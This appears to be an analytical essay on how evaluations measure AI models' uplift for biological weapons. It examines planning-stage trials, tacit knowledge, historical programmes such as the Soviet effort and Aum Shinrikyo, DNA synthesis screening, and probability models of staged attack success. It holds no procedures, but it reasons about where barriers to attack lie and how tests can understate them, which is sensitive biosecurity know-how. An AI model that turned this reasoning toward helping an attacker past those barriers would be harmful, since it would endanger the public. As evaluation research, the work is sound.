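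OpenAI's accuracy scale also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. Walsh noted that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A model that supplied the missing step would then appear to have taught the participant everything that followed, and a model that helped only with later steps might appear useless.

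Too much changed between the trials for their scores to show a trend. Comparisons within each trial are more reliable, and in most of them the group with the model did better.

### Why is a higher score not a workable plan?

Most marking schemes give partial credit, but one missed step is often enough to make a laboratory procedure fail. A plan can therefore improve a great deal and still not work. People using Opus 4.5 earned about two-thirds of the marks but missed nearly a third of the gates, and missing any one of those would probably have ruined the result.

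A simple model shows the size of the difference. Suppose that each protocol has the same chance of passing each of the 18 gates, and that passing one does not affect the others. If protocols miss an average of m gates, then

chance of passing all 18 = (1 − m/18)¹⁸.

The chance of a flawless protocol is about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, with 6.6 missed gates, and about 0.7% for Mythos Preview, with 4.3. That is roughly 27 times more likely with the newer model, but more than 99 in 100 of its protocols would still have at least one fatal error. These percentages are only illustrations because they assume that errors are independent. In practice, a weak writer makes several errors, and almost everyone may fail a hard step.

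The same calculation helps to explain why Anthropic changed its threshold. The company used to treat an average below 4.5 missed gates as an important signal. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better represented the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. In the simple model, an average of 4.5 corresponds to a 0.6% chance of a flawless protocol, and an average of 1.8 to a 15% chance. The stricter threshold is easier to defend as a sign that people can write usable instructions. It also changed the outcome two months later, because Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 was below the old threshold but above the new one.

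Even a perfect score would mean only that the written instructions contained no error the graders were looking for. Anthropic says a significant "protocol-to-execution gap" would remain, because the procedure is difficult even for experts with the right instructions.

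## Why is carrying out a plan harder than writing one?

Carrying out a plan takes materials, manual skill and the ability to keep a project going, usually in secret. A written plan helps much more with some of these than with others.

The difficulties multiply. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. If all seven must work, the chance of success is

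0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

Olvera concludes that the overall chance of success would stay extremely low even if a language model helped with some of the steps. That is true if it helps with one or two, since making a single step certain to succeed would only double the overall chance, to 1.6%. But a model that raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 80% would raise the overall chance to about 21%. The effect therefore depends on how many steps a model helps with and how much it helps with each.

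### Materials and facilities

A plan can include a list of supplies and equipment, an estimate of their cost and a proposed place to work. Graders can check that the list is complete and the items suit the task, but not that a supplier would accept the order or that the goods would arrive in usable condition. A participant can write "rent a laboratory" in a few seconds, but graders have to guess whether someone in the attacker's position could do it without attracting attention.

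Equipment also breaks, goes out of adjustment and needs servicing. An ordinary laboratory calls a technician, as Olvera points out, but a secret one risks exposure each time it does. Biological materials spoil, and scientists have not always published how long a delay each one can withstand. According to military research that Olvera cites, access to equipment has been a primary limit on what non-state groups have achieved.

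Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls delay deliveries and can also change the work itself. A covert programme has to collect its equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work well together or suit the task. Its scientists then need new experiments to make up for the mismatch, because their plan assumed different equipment.

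*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, argues that getting materials may not remain a bottleneck. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and the spread of amateur laboratories could make equipment and supplies easier to get, and some kinds of knowledge help people get them. Tests of knowledge would hardly matter if materials were the only real bottleneck, so these are good reasons to keep testing what models know. They don't help a grader judge whether the author of a particular plan could get the materials today.

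### Manual skill and judgement

Laboratory instructions leave much to the reader's judgment. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an earlier essay in the same series, Olvera describes how biologists move small amounts of liquid between containers, which they do at almost every step. The result depends on the liquid, the instrument, the worker's speed and even the weather, and students sometimes need more than 50 tries to get it right. The written instruction may be to do it "gently". An experienced worker knows by feel how gently, but a novice may ruin a sample without knowing why.

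A reader who had worked with such materials commented on the essay that this was a slight exaggeration. In their experience, basic coordination and familiarity with the instrument are enough for the vast majority of solutions, and introductory chemistry courses teach students to spot faulty measurements. Both accounts can be true if most steps are easy and a few are hard, and a project that needs every step to work would still depend on the hard ones.

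People often call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 about buyers and sellers who act on a local understanding they can't fully explain. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in 1966 that scientists rely on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. One of his examples was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do so.

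The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among physicists. In a study first published in 1974, he followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser. Talking to a go-between who knew about the device but had never built one was not enough. A language model is this kind of go-between, since it has never done laboratory work, but it has learned from the writings of many people who have.

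Even a sensible definition of tacit knowledge can cause trouble. The blogger behind Commoncog had defined it as "knowledge that cannot be captured through words alone", found that discussions quickly became confusing, and turned to Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Collins separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, because it is secret, because they assume that everyone knows it, or because they haven't noticed that it matters.
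- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's balance.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a community, as when a cyclist learns how people behave in a particular city's traffic.

Once somebody has written relational knowledge down, a plan can include it and a language model can repeat it. A plan's description of a bodily skill may shorten the practice a person needs, but nobody learns to balance by reading. Collective knowledge is even harder to write down, because it includes a sense of which results to trust and which rules experienced people ignore.

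Tests of models mostly cover the relational kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. People outside the field could answer some questions only by finding a paper's authors or knowing someone who worked in the field. Other questions had answers known only to people who had tried the procedure. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These scores are impressive, but a multiple-choice question can test only knowledge that someone has already put into words.

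Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. They interviewed weapons designers and argued that design depended on judgement, which older designers passed on to younger ones as they worked together. If a country stopped designing and testing for long enough, it might partly lose the ability even if it kept the documents. They called this "uninvention".

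### Organisation, secrecy and time

The Soviet biological weapons programme had trained staff, state money and its own documents, but still had trouble moving work between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two weapons that scientists designed at one institute and sent to other facilities for production. The receiving staff got extensive protocols and samples but couldn't make either weapon until some of the designers came to help. At a facility in Kazakhstan, one of the weapons took five years. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but the staff needed three more years of experiments to adapt the protocol to local equipment, skills and conditions, and the weapon they finally made differed from the original.

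Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that groups, as well as individuals, hold know-how. A team that has worked together for years knows more than any of its members, and it loses much of that knowledge when it breaks up. Organisations also differ in how well they help people learn from one another. Secret programmes tend to do this badly because managers who fear detection adopt arrangements that hinder learning. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records.

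Kathleen Vogel reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticised American threat assessments for focusing on new technology and published methods while neglecting the social conditions in which scientists make those methods work.

The Soviet cases don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, however. The five years in Kazakhstan included time spent adapting the work to a new site, and better documents might have shortened the delay. The staff eventually succeeded. Both cases also concern production for a state arsenal, so they are weaker evidence about a small group with a more modest aim.

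Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the usual example of a well-funded group that failed. Olvera estimates its wealth at about $1 billion and says its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In the early 1990s, the cult attempted a biological attack in Tokyo that harmed nobody, after its members made mistakes at several stages of the work. According to Olvera, the specialists had no experience of the particular tasks and didn't know how to check one stage before spending months on the next. The cult had assumed that hiring experts in the general field would be enough.

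The reader who disputed Olvera's account of laboratory skill also objected to this example, because they thought Aum had been so unusually incompetent that others might not repeat its failure. They mentioned a 1984 attack by followers of the Rajneesh movement as more methodical and relatively successful. Aum's failure also doesn't show that advice would have been useless. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the mistakes from a description of the work, if the members had known what to describe.

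Time matters because people can try again. Suppose that the group in Olvera's seven-step example can attempt each step up to three times and can always tell when it has failed. Its chance of completing one step rises from 50% to

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%,

and its chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 0.875⁷, or about 39%. But most of the gain disappears if the members can't recognise a failure, or if they fail each time for the same reason.

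A written plan can assign jobs, set a timetable and allow time for repeated attempts. Its author can anticipate common problems, but can't diagnose a failure that hasn't happened yet. When something fails, people in an open laboratory would ask a colleague, but people working in secret often can't, so a model's advice during the work could be more useful to them.

### Why doesn't the rarity of attacks settle the matter?

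Biological attacks are rare, as one would expect if execution is this hard. They make up about 0.017% of the terrorist attacks in the database that RAND cited. But the figure doesn't show which barrier kept the number so low.

Ten such attacks could result from 10,000 people trying and one in 1,000 succeeding, or from 20 people trying and half succeeding. If a new tool removed every practical difficulty, the first case would produce 10,000 attacks and the second 20. Someone who knew only that there had been ten attacks could not tell which case applied.

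Difficulty also affects how many people try. Someone who wants to kill may choose a gun or a bomb because a biological weapon seems too difficult. That person won't appear in a count of failed biological weapons projects. If the work became easier, or only looked easier, more people might attempt it.

Transformer points out that more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. But the restraint of trained biologists is weak evidence about people who have the motive but lack the training, and a model could make the most difference to those people.

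Better evidence probably exists but is not public. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the people who hold key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks keep it confidential to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a few historical cases and experiments with harmless substitutes.

### Is tacit knowledge a false comfort?

Brent and McKelvey, the RAND researchers who disagreed with the 2024 exercise, think evaluators have put too much weight on tacit knowledge. In the June 2025 version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they wrote that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires it. The version RAND published in December warns that such assessments may create a false sense of security.

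Brent and McKelvey begin their argument with a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned what he needed from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he kept notes that were partly a laboratory record and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use with animal viruses. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and take these as evidence that text can convey such work.

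From these examples, Brent and McKelvey list "elements of success" that language models can describe in words, such as getting materials and performing technical procedures. They then talk to three models from 2024 about a test case and judge the models' guidance to be accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

Others accept at least part of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can help troubleshoot laboratory errors and can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology is the lowering of such barriers.

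The bomber's case shows that someone can master a demanding technical project without formal training, but not how often people can. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and people who try something similar and give up leave few notes behind. The bomber also needed tacit knowledge, which he seems to have gained through practice, as he had to choose among alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. Because he had no language model, his case is also better evidence about absolute risk than about uplift.

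The inference from explosives to biology is harder to defend. A task with many stages can still tolerate mistakes, while a simpler one can fail for reasons the worker never sees. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, but in biology an unwanted organism can multiply until it ruins the work. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons but killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical one. One group's record can't prove a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that success in chemistry carries over to biology.

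The conversations with the models, like a planning-stage exercise, are evidence only about the quality of text.

Part of the dispute comes from how tacit knowledge is defined. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey's definition implies that knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone expresses it in words. By that definition, a model that explains a laboratory trick reduces the amount of tacit knowledge. But the explanation doesn't give the user practice, and the skills the user still lacks may be the ones that decide whether the work succeeds.

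Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument, though she doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side. But she objects to analysts who treat this as the only kind, because people also have knowledge that they are unaware of or that belongs to a team. In her view, even perfect instructions don't give people laboratory skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions.

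She adds that novices can't tell good advice from bad. A SecureBio and RAND analysis of transcripts from a laboratory trial offers some support for this. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The finding also complicates her case, because newer models may make fewer errors. If bad advice held the novices back, their results would underestimate how much a more accurate model could help them.

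Ben Ouagrham-Gormley overstates the difficulty when she writes that replicating past work requires every form of tacit knowledge and that no individual can possess them all. Taken literally, this would mean nobody working alone could ever repeat a result. Her main historical cases also predate language models. The designers who travelled to the Soviet production sites brought practical skills, but they must also have answered questions, and a model can now answer some of those.

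The disagreement is about how much of the necessary know-how is relational, in Collins's sense, and how quickly people can learn the rest with a good coach. Brent and McKelvey are right that evaluators should not count tacit knowledge as a barrier without measuring it, but they haven't shown that the barrier is gone.

The remedies differ too. Brent and McKelvey want new benchmarks that test whether models can guide users through the elements of success. These would cover more of the project but still mainly test the models' guidance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI tools in real experiments and how they deal with problems. Her proposal comes closer to testing execution, although observing trained scientists would not show what novices can do.

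### Barriers can move

A finding about which barriers matter can go out of date even if the models stay the same. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. As The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports, the letter warned of a real possibility that knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode". The signatories wanted to strengthen the barrier to getting materials in case the knowledge barrier weakened.

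DNA suppliers screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces private efforts to prevent misuse back to 2002 and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Suppliers screened voluntarily for most of that time.

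On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, use screening systems that a federal standards agency has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

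The rules don't cover privately funded buyers, though suppliers that also serve covered buyers may choose to screen everyone. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirements to the whole market. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects the policy to make misuse more difficult. However, the standards agency will have to do much of the work quickly, and it may not get the money. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers.

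A change of this kind can alter the absolute risk without altering the uplift. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the materials and, once they have them, a 2% chance of success without a model and 6% with one. The overall chances are then 1% and 3%. If new rules cut the chance of getting the materials to 25%, the overall chances fall to 0.5% and 1.5%. The ratio U is 3 in both cases, but the model now adds one successful project per 100 attempts instead of two. Graders would probably give the same written plans the same grades before and after the change, unless they took the new rules into account.

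## How can a test of plans misjudge the risk?

However good the plan is, an attacker will fail if they can't get the materials or if they ruin the work. Risk analysts express this by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this method to look for danger limits that the large AI companies could share. The same multiplication explains how grades for plans can overstate or understate the risk.

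### Success as a product of stages

Take someone who has already decided to cause harm, so that four stages remain. The chance of overall success is

P = p(plan) × p(materials) × p(production) × p(use).

Each p is a conditional probability, the chance that someone who has got through all the earlier stages also gets through that one. This makes the formula exact. As Anterola and colleagues point out, it is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the stages to be independent. Errors come from the numbers people put into it. For biology those numbers are expert guesses, because nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened.

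A model may change any of the four chances. Dividing a stage's chance with the model by its chance without the model gives a stage ratio, r, and the overall uplift is the product of the ratios:

U = r(plan) × r(materials) × r(production) × r(use).

Suppose the chances without a model are 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.2. These numbers are invented, like all those in the table. Their product is 0.002, or two successes in 1,000 attempts.

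| Invented case | Plan | Materials | Production | Use | Overall chance | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | – |
| Model helps only with production | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.0060 | 3 |
| Model helps only with planning | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 1.8 |

A model that raises the chance of production from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the overall chance. But people would write the same plans with it as without it, so graders would find no uplift. The model that helps with planning would show a large uplift in a planning-stage exercise, although it adds less to the overall chance.

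The starting chance of success at each step limits how much a model can help. No probability can exceed 1, so perfect planning advice could at most double the overall chance in this example, while perfect help with production could raise it twentyfold. For people who can hardly plan at all, help with planning might make the larger difference.

Now suppose that production almost never works, with a 0.0005 chance of success instead of 0.05. The overall chance of success without a model is then 2 in 100,000, and better planning raises it to 3.6 in 100,000. The plans improve as much as before, and U is still 1.8. But the model adds only 1.6 successes per 100,000 attempts, compared with 160 when production was easier.

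Anterola and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they sketch a trigger for stricter safeguards. They would count uplift only if it came mainly from the stages where physical work and tacit knowledge are the obstacles, because they think gains at the information stages leave the chance of success unchanged. But under their own formula, doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance, however unlikely success is at the other stages. The gain is small only in absolute terms, whereas their trigger is a ratio. Their restriction would be easier to defend if the people who need help with a plan nearly always failed at later stages.

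Some stages also have more than one way through. If an attacker can try several independent routes, the chance of passing the stage is 1 minus the chance that every route fails. Three routes with an invented 10% chance each give

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Anterola and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats such a stage as a single route will underestimate the risk. Graders can easily make this mistake, because a written plan usually describes only one route, while an attacker who fails may try another.

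The formula also allows only two outcomes for each stage, success and failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that such a model misses cases in which the quality of one step affects the next. It also discusses help with strategy and with choosing the next step of an attack, and this help doesn't belong to any single stage. A better plan may therefore also raise the chances of success at later stages, and its grade would then matter more than its place as one stage in the formula suggests.

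A plan's grade also can't simply be used as p(plan). The top of RAND's scale described a flawless plan that was "fully achievable", so the experts had to guess from the written plan how the later stages would go. Anterola and colleagues note that RAND scored whole plans rather than separate stages, so nobody can work out the stage ratios from its results.

### Is planning "necessary but not sufficient"?

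Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a popular reassuring argument in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023). He wrote that ChatGPT can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, such as finding a good coach, but that winning one remains really hard. He thought building a biological weapon would remain hard for the same reason, and that most of the biologists he had asked agreed. Mouton and colleagues cite him in a note to the RAND study, where they describe planning as a necessary but not sufficient step.

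For absolute risk, it is partly true that a test of plans errs on the side of caution. An attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, and a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. If only one attacker in ten has a workable plan, at most one in ten can succeed, and the harder stages after planning can only reduce that share.

Uplift has no such limit. In the invented case where the model tripled the chance of production, planning was necessary and the later stages were harder, yet the planning grades would have been no use for estimating the model's effect. Hard stages leave more room for a model to help. The biologists Ng consulted may well be right that an attack would be difficult even with AI, but AI could still make it 10% more likely to succeed, or ten times more likely.

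*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter article from Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, for example, concludes from the null result of OpenAI's written test that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk" that someone could build a biological weapon. The written answers could support that claim about the whole project only if GPT-4 were no help once the work began, which OpenAI had not tested.

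Ng made a related argument in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter to readers after the Senate forum. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If a tool speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains.

That is correct for effort, which adds up across stages, but the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose planning takes 10 days of a 100-day project and only one person in ten gets the plan right. A model that made planning instant and faultless would save 10% of the time and make success ten times as likely. A model could also save weeks at a stage where nobody was failing, but that wouldn't change the chance of success unless people used the time for more attempts.

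Ng's Senate statement recommends a better method, which is listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the probabilities. Ng also called for detailed work of this kind on biological weapons. To estimate uplift, analysts would have to do the calculation twice, with and without the model, and have evidence about every step.

The limit on absolute risk is not secure either, because people can change a plan after the graders have finished with it. An attacker needs a workable plan by the end of the project, not on the day of grading. Suppose that 10% of first plans are workable, and that half of the people with bad plans find and correct the faults as they work. The share who end up with a workable plan is

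10% + (90% × 50%) = 55%,

more than five times the supposed maximum. These figures are invented, but RAND's grading scale allows for exactly this kind of repair. A plan scored 5 if it had "several modest flaws, requiring some attention", and 3 if it needed substantial revision. Attackers with enough time would have every reason to revise it. Some mistakes are harder to undo, of course, such as an unsuitable goal that the author recognises only after a year's work.

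A model might also help people fix bad plans. Suppose 10% of plans are workable at the start, with or without the model. If the model raised the share of bad plans that people manage to fix from 10% to 50%, the share of people who ended up with a workable plan would rise from 19% to 55%. A test that scored only the initial plans would not detect this increase.

### Why a helpful model can look harmless

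Most of the help in that last example comes after something has gone wrong, and a planning-stage exercise ends before then. Olvera gives an example of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Allowing three independent tries per step raises the overall chance of success from under 1% to about 39%, but only for people who always notice when they have failed.

Suppose instead that people notice only some of their failures, and that an unnoticed one ruins the project. If d is the chance of noticing, the chance of completing a step within three tries is

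0.5 × (1 + 0.5d + 0.25d²).

People who notice one failure in five have about a 1.6% chance of completing all seven steps, compared with about 26% if they notice nine in ten. A model that only helped them notice failures at this higher rate would make success about 16 times as likely, without changing the plan or making any step easier.

Real gains would probably be smaller, because people often repeat the same mistake, though a good adviser might suggest another cause of the failure. Users also have to ask useful questions. Transformer reports that models can "troubleshoot specific problems for people who know what to ask for", and a novice may not know. But planning-stage exercises leave out troubleshooting altogether. Graders identify the flaws in a plan but don't return it to its author to see whether a model would help correct them.

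A planning test can also understate how much a chatbot would help, because the control group can use scientific papers and search engines, which are good for planning but less useful for diagnosing failures. A member of one RAND team with a language model said the team could "go into a paper and get 90 percent" of what it needed. But a paper describes how its own experiment succeeded, not why a stranger's attempt failed. To search for the cause of a failure, people also need to describe it in the words that others use, whereas a chatbot can start from a vague description and ask for more detail.

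Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". If that difference is larger for diagnosing a failed experiment than for planning one, a model that helps people only as much as the internet does in a planning exercise could still help them much more in a laboratory. The difference might not be larger, since the internet also has equipment manuals and forums where people discuss failed experiments. A confident but wrong diagnosis could also waste more of a user's time than no diagnosis. Only a comparison of people doing laboratory work with the model and with the internet could show whether the model helps more.

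Low grades can also conceal progress. On RAND's scale, a score of 2 meant that a plan was "extremely unlikely to succeed". That could describe a chance of one in a million and arguably also one in 1,000, so a plan could become a thousand times more likely to work without its score rising. Similarly, if a model removed four of a plan's five fatal errors, the plan would still fail, but the model's successor would have to remove only one more. Counting errors, as Anthropic's protocol trials did, reduces this problem. RAND's main teams mostly scored between 2 and 5, so graders had some room to record an improvement.

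A model may also help at many steps, but too little at each to detect. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), about a protein model, cites a 2020 argument by Sandberg and Nelson that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. The paper's conclusion that ESM3 could ease four of seven steps depends on subjective judgement, but Sandberg and Nelson's general argument is sound. In Olvera's example, raising the chance of success at every step from 50% to 60% would make overall success about 3.6 times as likely. A trial of only one of those steps would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

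Few studies cover enough stages to detect this. In late 2024, Peppin and colleagues found that most published work dealt with either access to information and planning or specialised biological tools. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues described a similar imbalance. Most tests covered the stages where information is the main obstacle, and there were no agreed tests for the last stages of production and use.

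A model can even increase the danger without improving anyone's chances. Expected harm, in the formula that Anterola and colleagues use, is

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The first of these terms depends on how many people think an attack is worth trying. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people who would use such help. Suppose 100 skilled people each attempt an attack with a 1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. A new model doesn't improve their chances, but it leads 1,000 novices to try, each with a 0.2% chance. The expected number of successes rises from one to three, even though the average chance per attempt falls from 1% to about 0.27%.

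An evaluator who looked only at the average chance of success would conclude that the model made attackers less likely to succeed. A planning-stage exercise would also miss the extra attempts, because it doesn't test intent. The model could also reduce the risk, if a would-be attacker wasted a year on a project that couldn't work instead of using a simpler weapon.

### Why a model can look more dangerous than it is

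Language models readily supply details, and graders tend to reward detail, but some of it will be wrong in ways that a busy expert won't notice. Suppose a plan depends on 30 details and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 30 are right is only about 21%. A grader who has time to check 10 of them will find no mistake in about 60% of the plans, but only 36% of those plans will be right throughout. A person working with a search engine may leave gaps and lose marks for them, but they can see a gap and try to fill it, while nobody looks for the correct version of a detail that already seems right.

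Average scores fell after RAND's experts discussed the plans, which suggests that some experts had missed faults on a first reading. Mouton and colleagues report that the experts agreed about most plans from the start and changed their scores only modestly. But their agreement doesn't prove they were right, since people with similar training may overlook the same faults.

Errors that graders miss in the model group's plans inflate the estimates of both uplift and absolute risk. Underestimating a practical barrier, such as a supplier's refusal, often inflates only the estimate of absolute risk, because the barrier applies to both groups. If graders assume a 50% chance of getting the materials and the true chance is 5%, they will overestimate the absolute risk tenfold, but the mistake cancels out of U because it inflates the numerator and the denominator equally.

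Comparing teams with and without a model doesn't cancel out the errors in grading plans if the teams with the model choose different kinds of plan. The RAND team that wrote the best of the 12 main plans avoided some of the hard biology by relying on outsiders for part of the work. Mouton and colleagues thought this was a thoughtful choice, and the team's biology score was nearly as high as that of the internet-only team in the same scenario. But real outsiders could refuse, ask questions or call the police, and grading a written plan doesn't test for that. The team had a language model, though it isn't clear from the chat logs whether the model was responsible for the high score. If using a model did lead people to choose solutions that look easy on paper, their scores would rise more than their chances of carrying out the plan.

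A team can also get a better grade by attempting less. Mouton and colleagues found that teams disagreed about how attainable their objectives were and that some pursued lesser aims. In the hardest scenario, anything short of complete success counted as failure, while the easiest had fairly modest goals. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of harming 1,000 people and another has a 5% chance of harming 20. The expected harm is 10 people for the first plan and one person for the second, but graders who score feasibility would rate the second higher. If a model only made its users more realistic, they could score higher while planning something less dangerous. If it made them more ambitious, they could score lower while planning something more dangerous.

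### When the same people succeed at every stage

Olvera's figure of under 1% is correct if each 50% is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier steps will complete the next one. But experts often estimate a step's difficulty by thinking about how many people in a typical group would manage it. People who reach the later steps are more able than a typical group, because the less able have dropped out. Multiplying the experts' estimates then makes success look less likely than it is.

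In the extreme case, half of the people can do everything and the other half can do nothing. Every step has a 50% success rate in the whole group, and so does the entire project. For a milder case, suppose that a fifth of the group are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the rest have a 40% chance. The average for any one step is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen person completes all seven is

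(0.2 × 0.9⁷) + (0.8 × 0.4⁷) ≈ 9.7%.

That is about 12 times Olvera's figure, even without second tries, and almost all the successes come from the skilled fifth. Anterola and colleagues deal with this in biology by estimating the chances separately for different kinds of attacker, from novices to state programmes. This correction is sensible, though people in the same category still differ. The same researchers leave such correlations out of their model of cyberattacks.

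The same problem can make an estimate of uplift far too high. Suppose a group of 1,000 people includes 100 who are skilled. The skilled people can write a workable plan without help, and half of them can then carry it out. The other 900 can neither write a workable plan nor carry one out if given it. Without a model, the group produces 100 workable plans and 50 successes. If everyone gets a model that writes perfect plans but doesn't help with anything else, the group produces 1,000 workable plans, ten times as many, but the number of successes stays at 50.

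Among people with a workable plan, the chance of carrying it out has fallen from 50% to 5%, because most of them are now unskilled. The ratio is 10 for planning and 0.1 for execution, so the chain rule still holds and U is 10 × 0.1 = 1.

An evaluator could easily get this wrong by testing planning and execution separately. The planning test would give a ratio of 10. For the execution test, the evaluator might give everyone the same good plan and ask them to carry it out with or without the model. About 5% of each group would succeed, a ratio of 1. Multiplying the two ratios would suggest a tenfold uplift, even though the model produced no additional successes.

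A test of plans instead understates the risk when some people can plan and others have the practical skill. Suppose that 100 people can write a plan but can't carry it out, another 100 can carry out a plan but can't write one, and everyone works alone. Nobody succeeds. A model that writes plans for the second group would double the number of workable plans, but it would raise the number of successes from zero to 100. Teams can recruit both kinds of people without using a model, so this error matters most for individuals. Evaluators would have to follow the same people from planning through execution to detect it.

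## Can execution be tested without doing harm?

Evaluators can't ask anyone to carry out a biological attack, but they can test parts of execution with harmless substitutes. Each substitute keeps only some of what makes the real work hard.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about failed experiments | Finding the cause of a described failure | Noticing the failure, doing the work, trying the remedy |
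| Grading a model's laboratory instructions | Correct and complete steps | Whether anyone could follow them |
| Written tasks for novices with a model | Asking the model questions and judging its answers | Materials, manual skill, feedback from the work |
| Harmless laboratory work | Manual skill, equipment, real failures | Secrecy, getting materials, often the links between tasks |
| A computer attack on a closed network | The whole chain of steps | Usually the defenders and the human attacker |

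### Written troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, comes closer to laboratory work than most written tests do. The two groups developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. A question presents an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks models' scores, says the questions cover knowledge that is necessary for competent laboratory work and hard to find on the web. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* adds that they test tacit and visual knowledge as well as fundamentals.

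Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original comparison, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities. TakeoverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so that figure probably understates what the best ones can now do.

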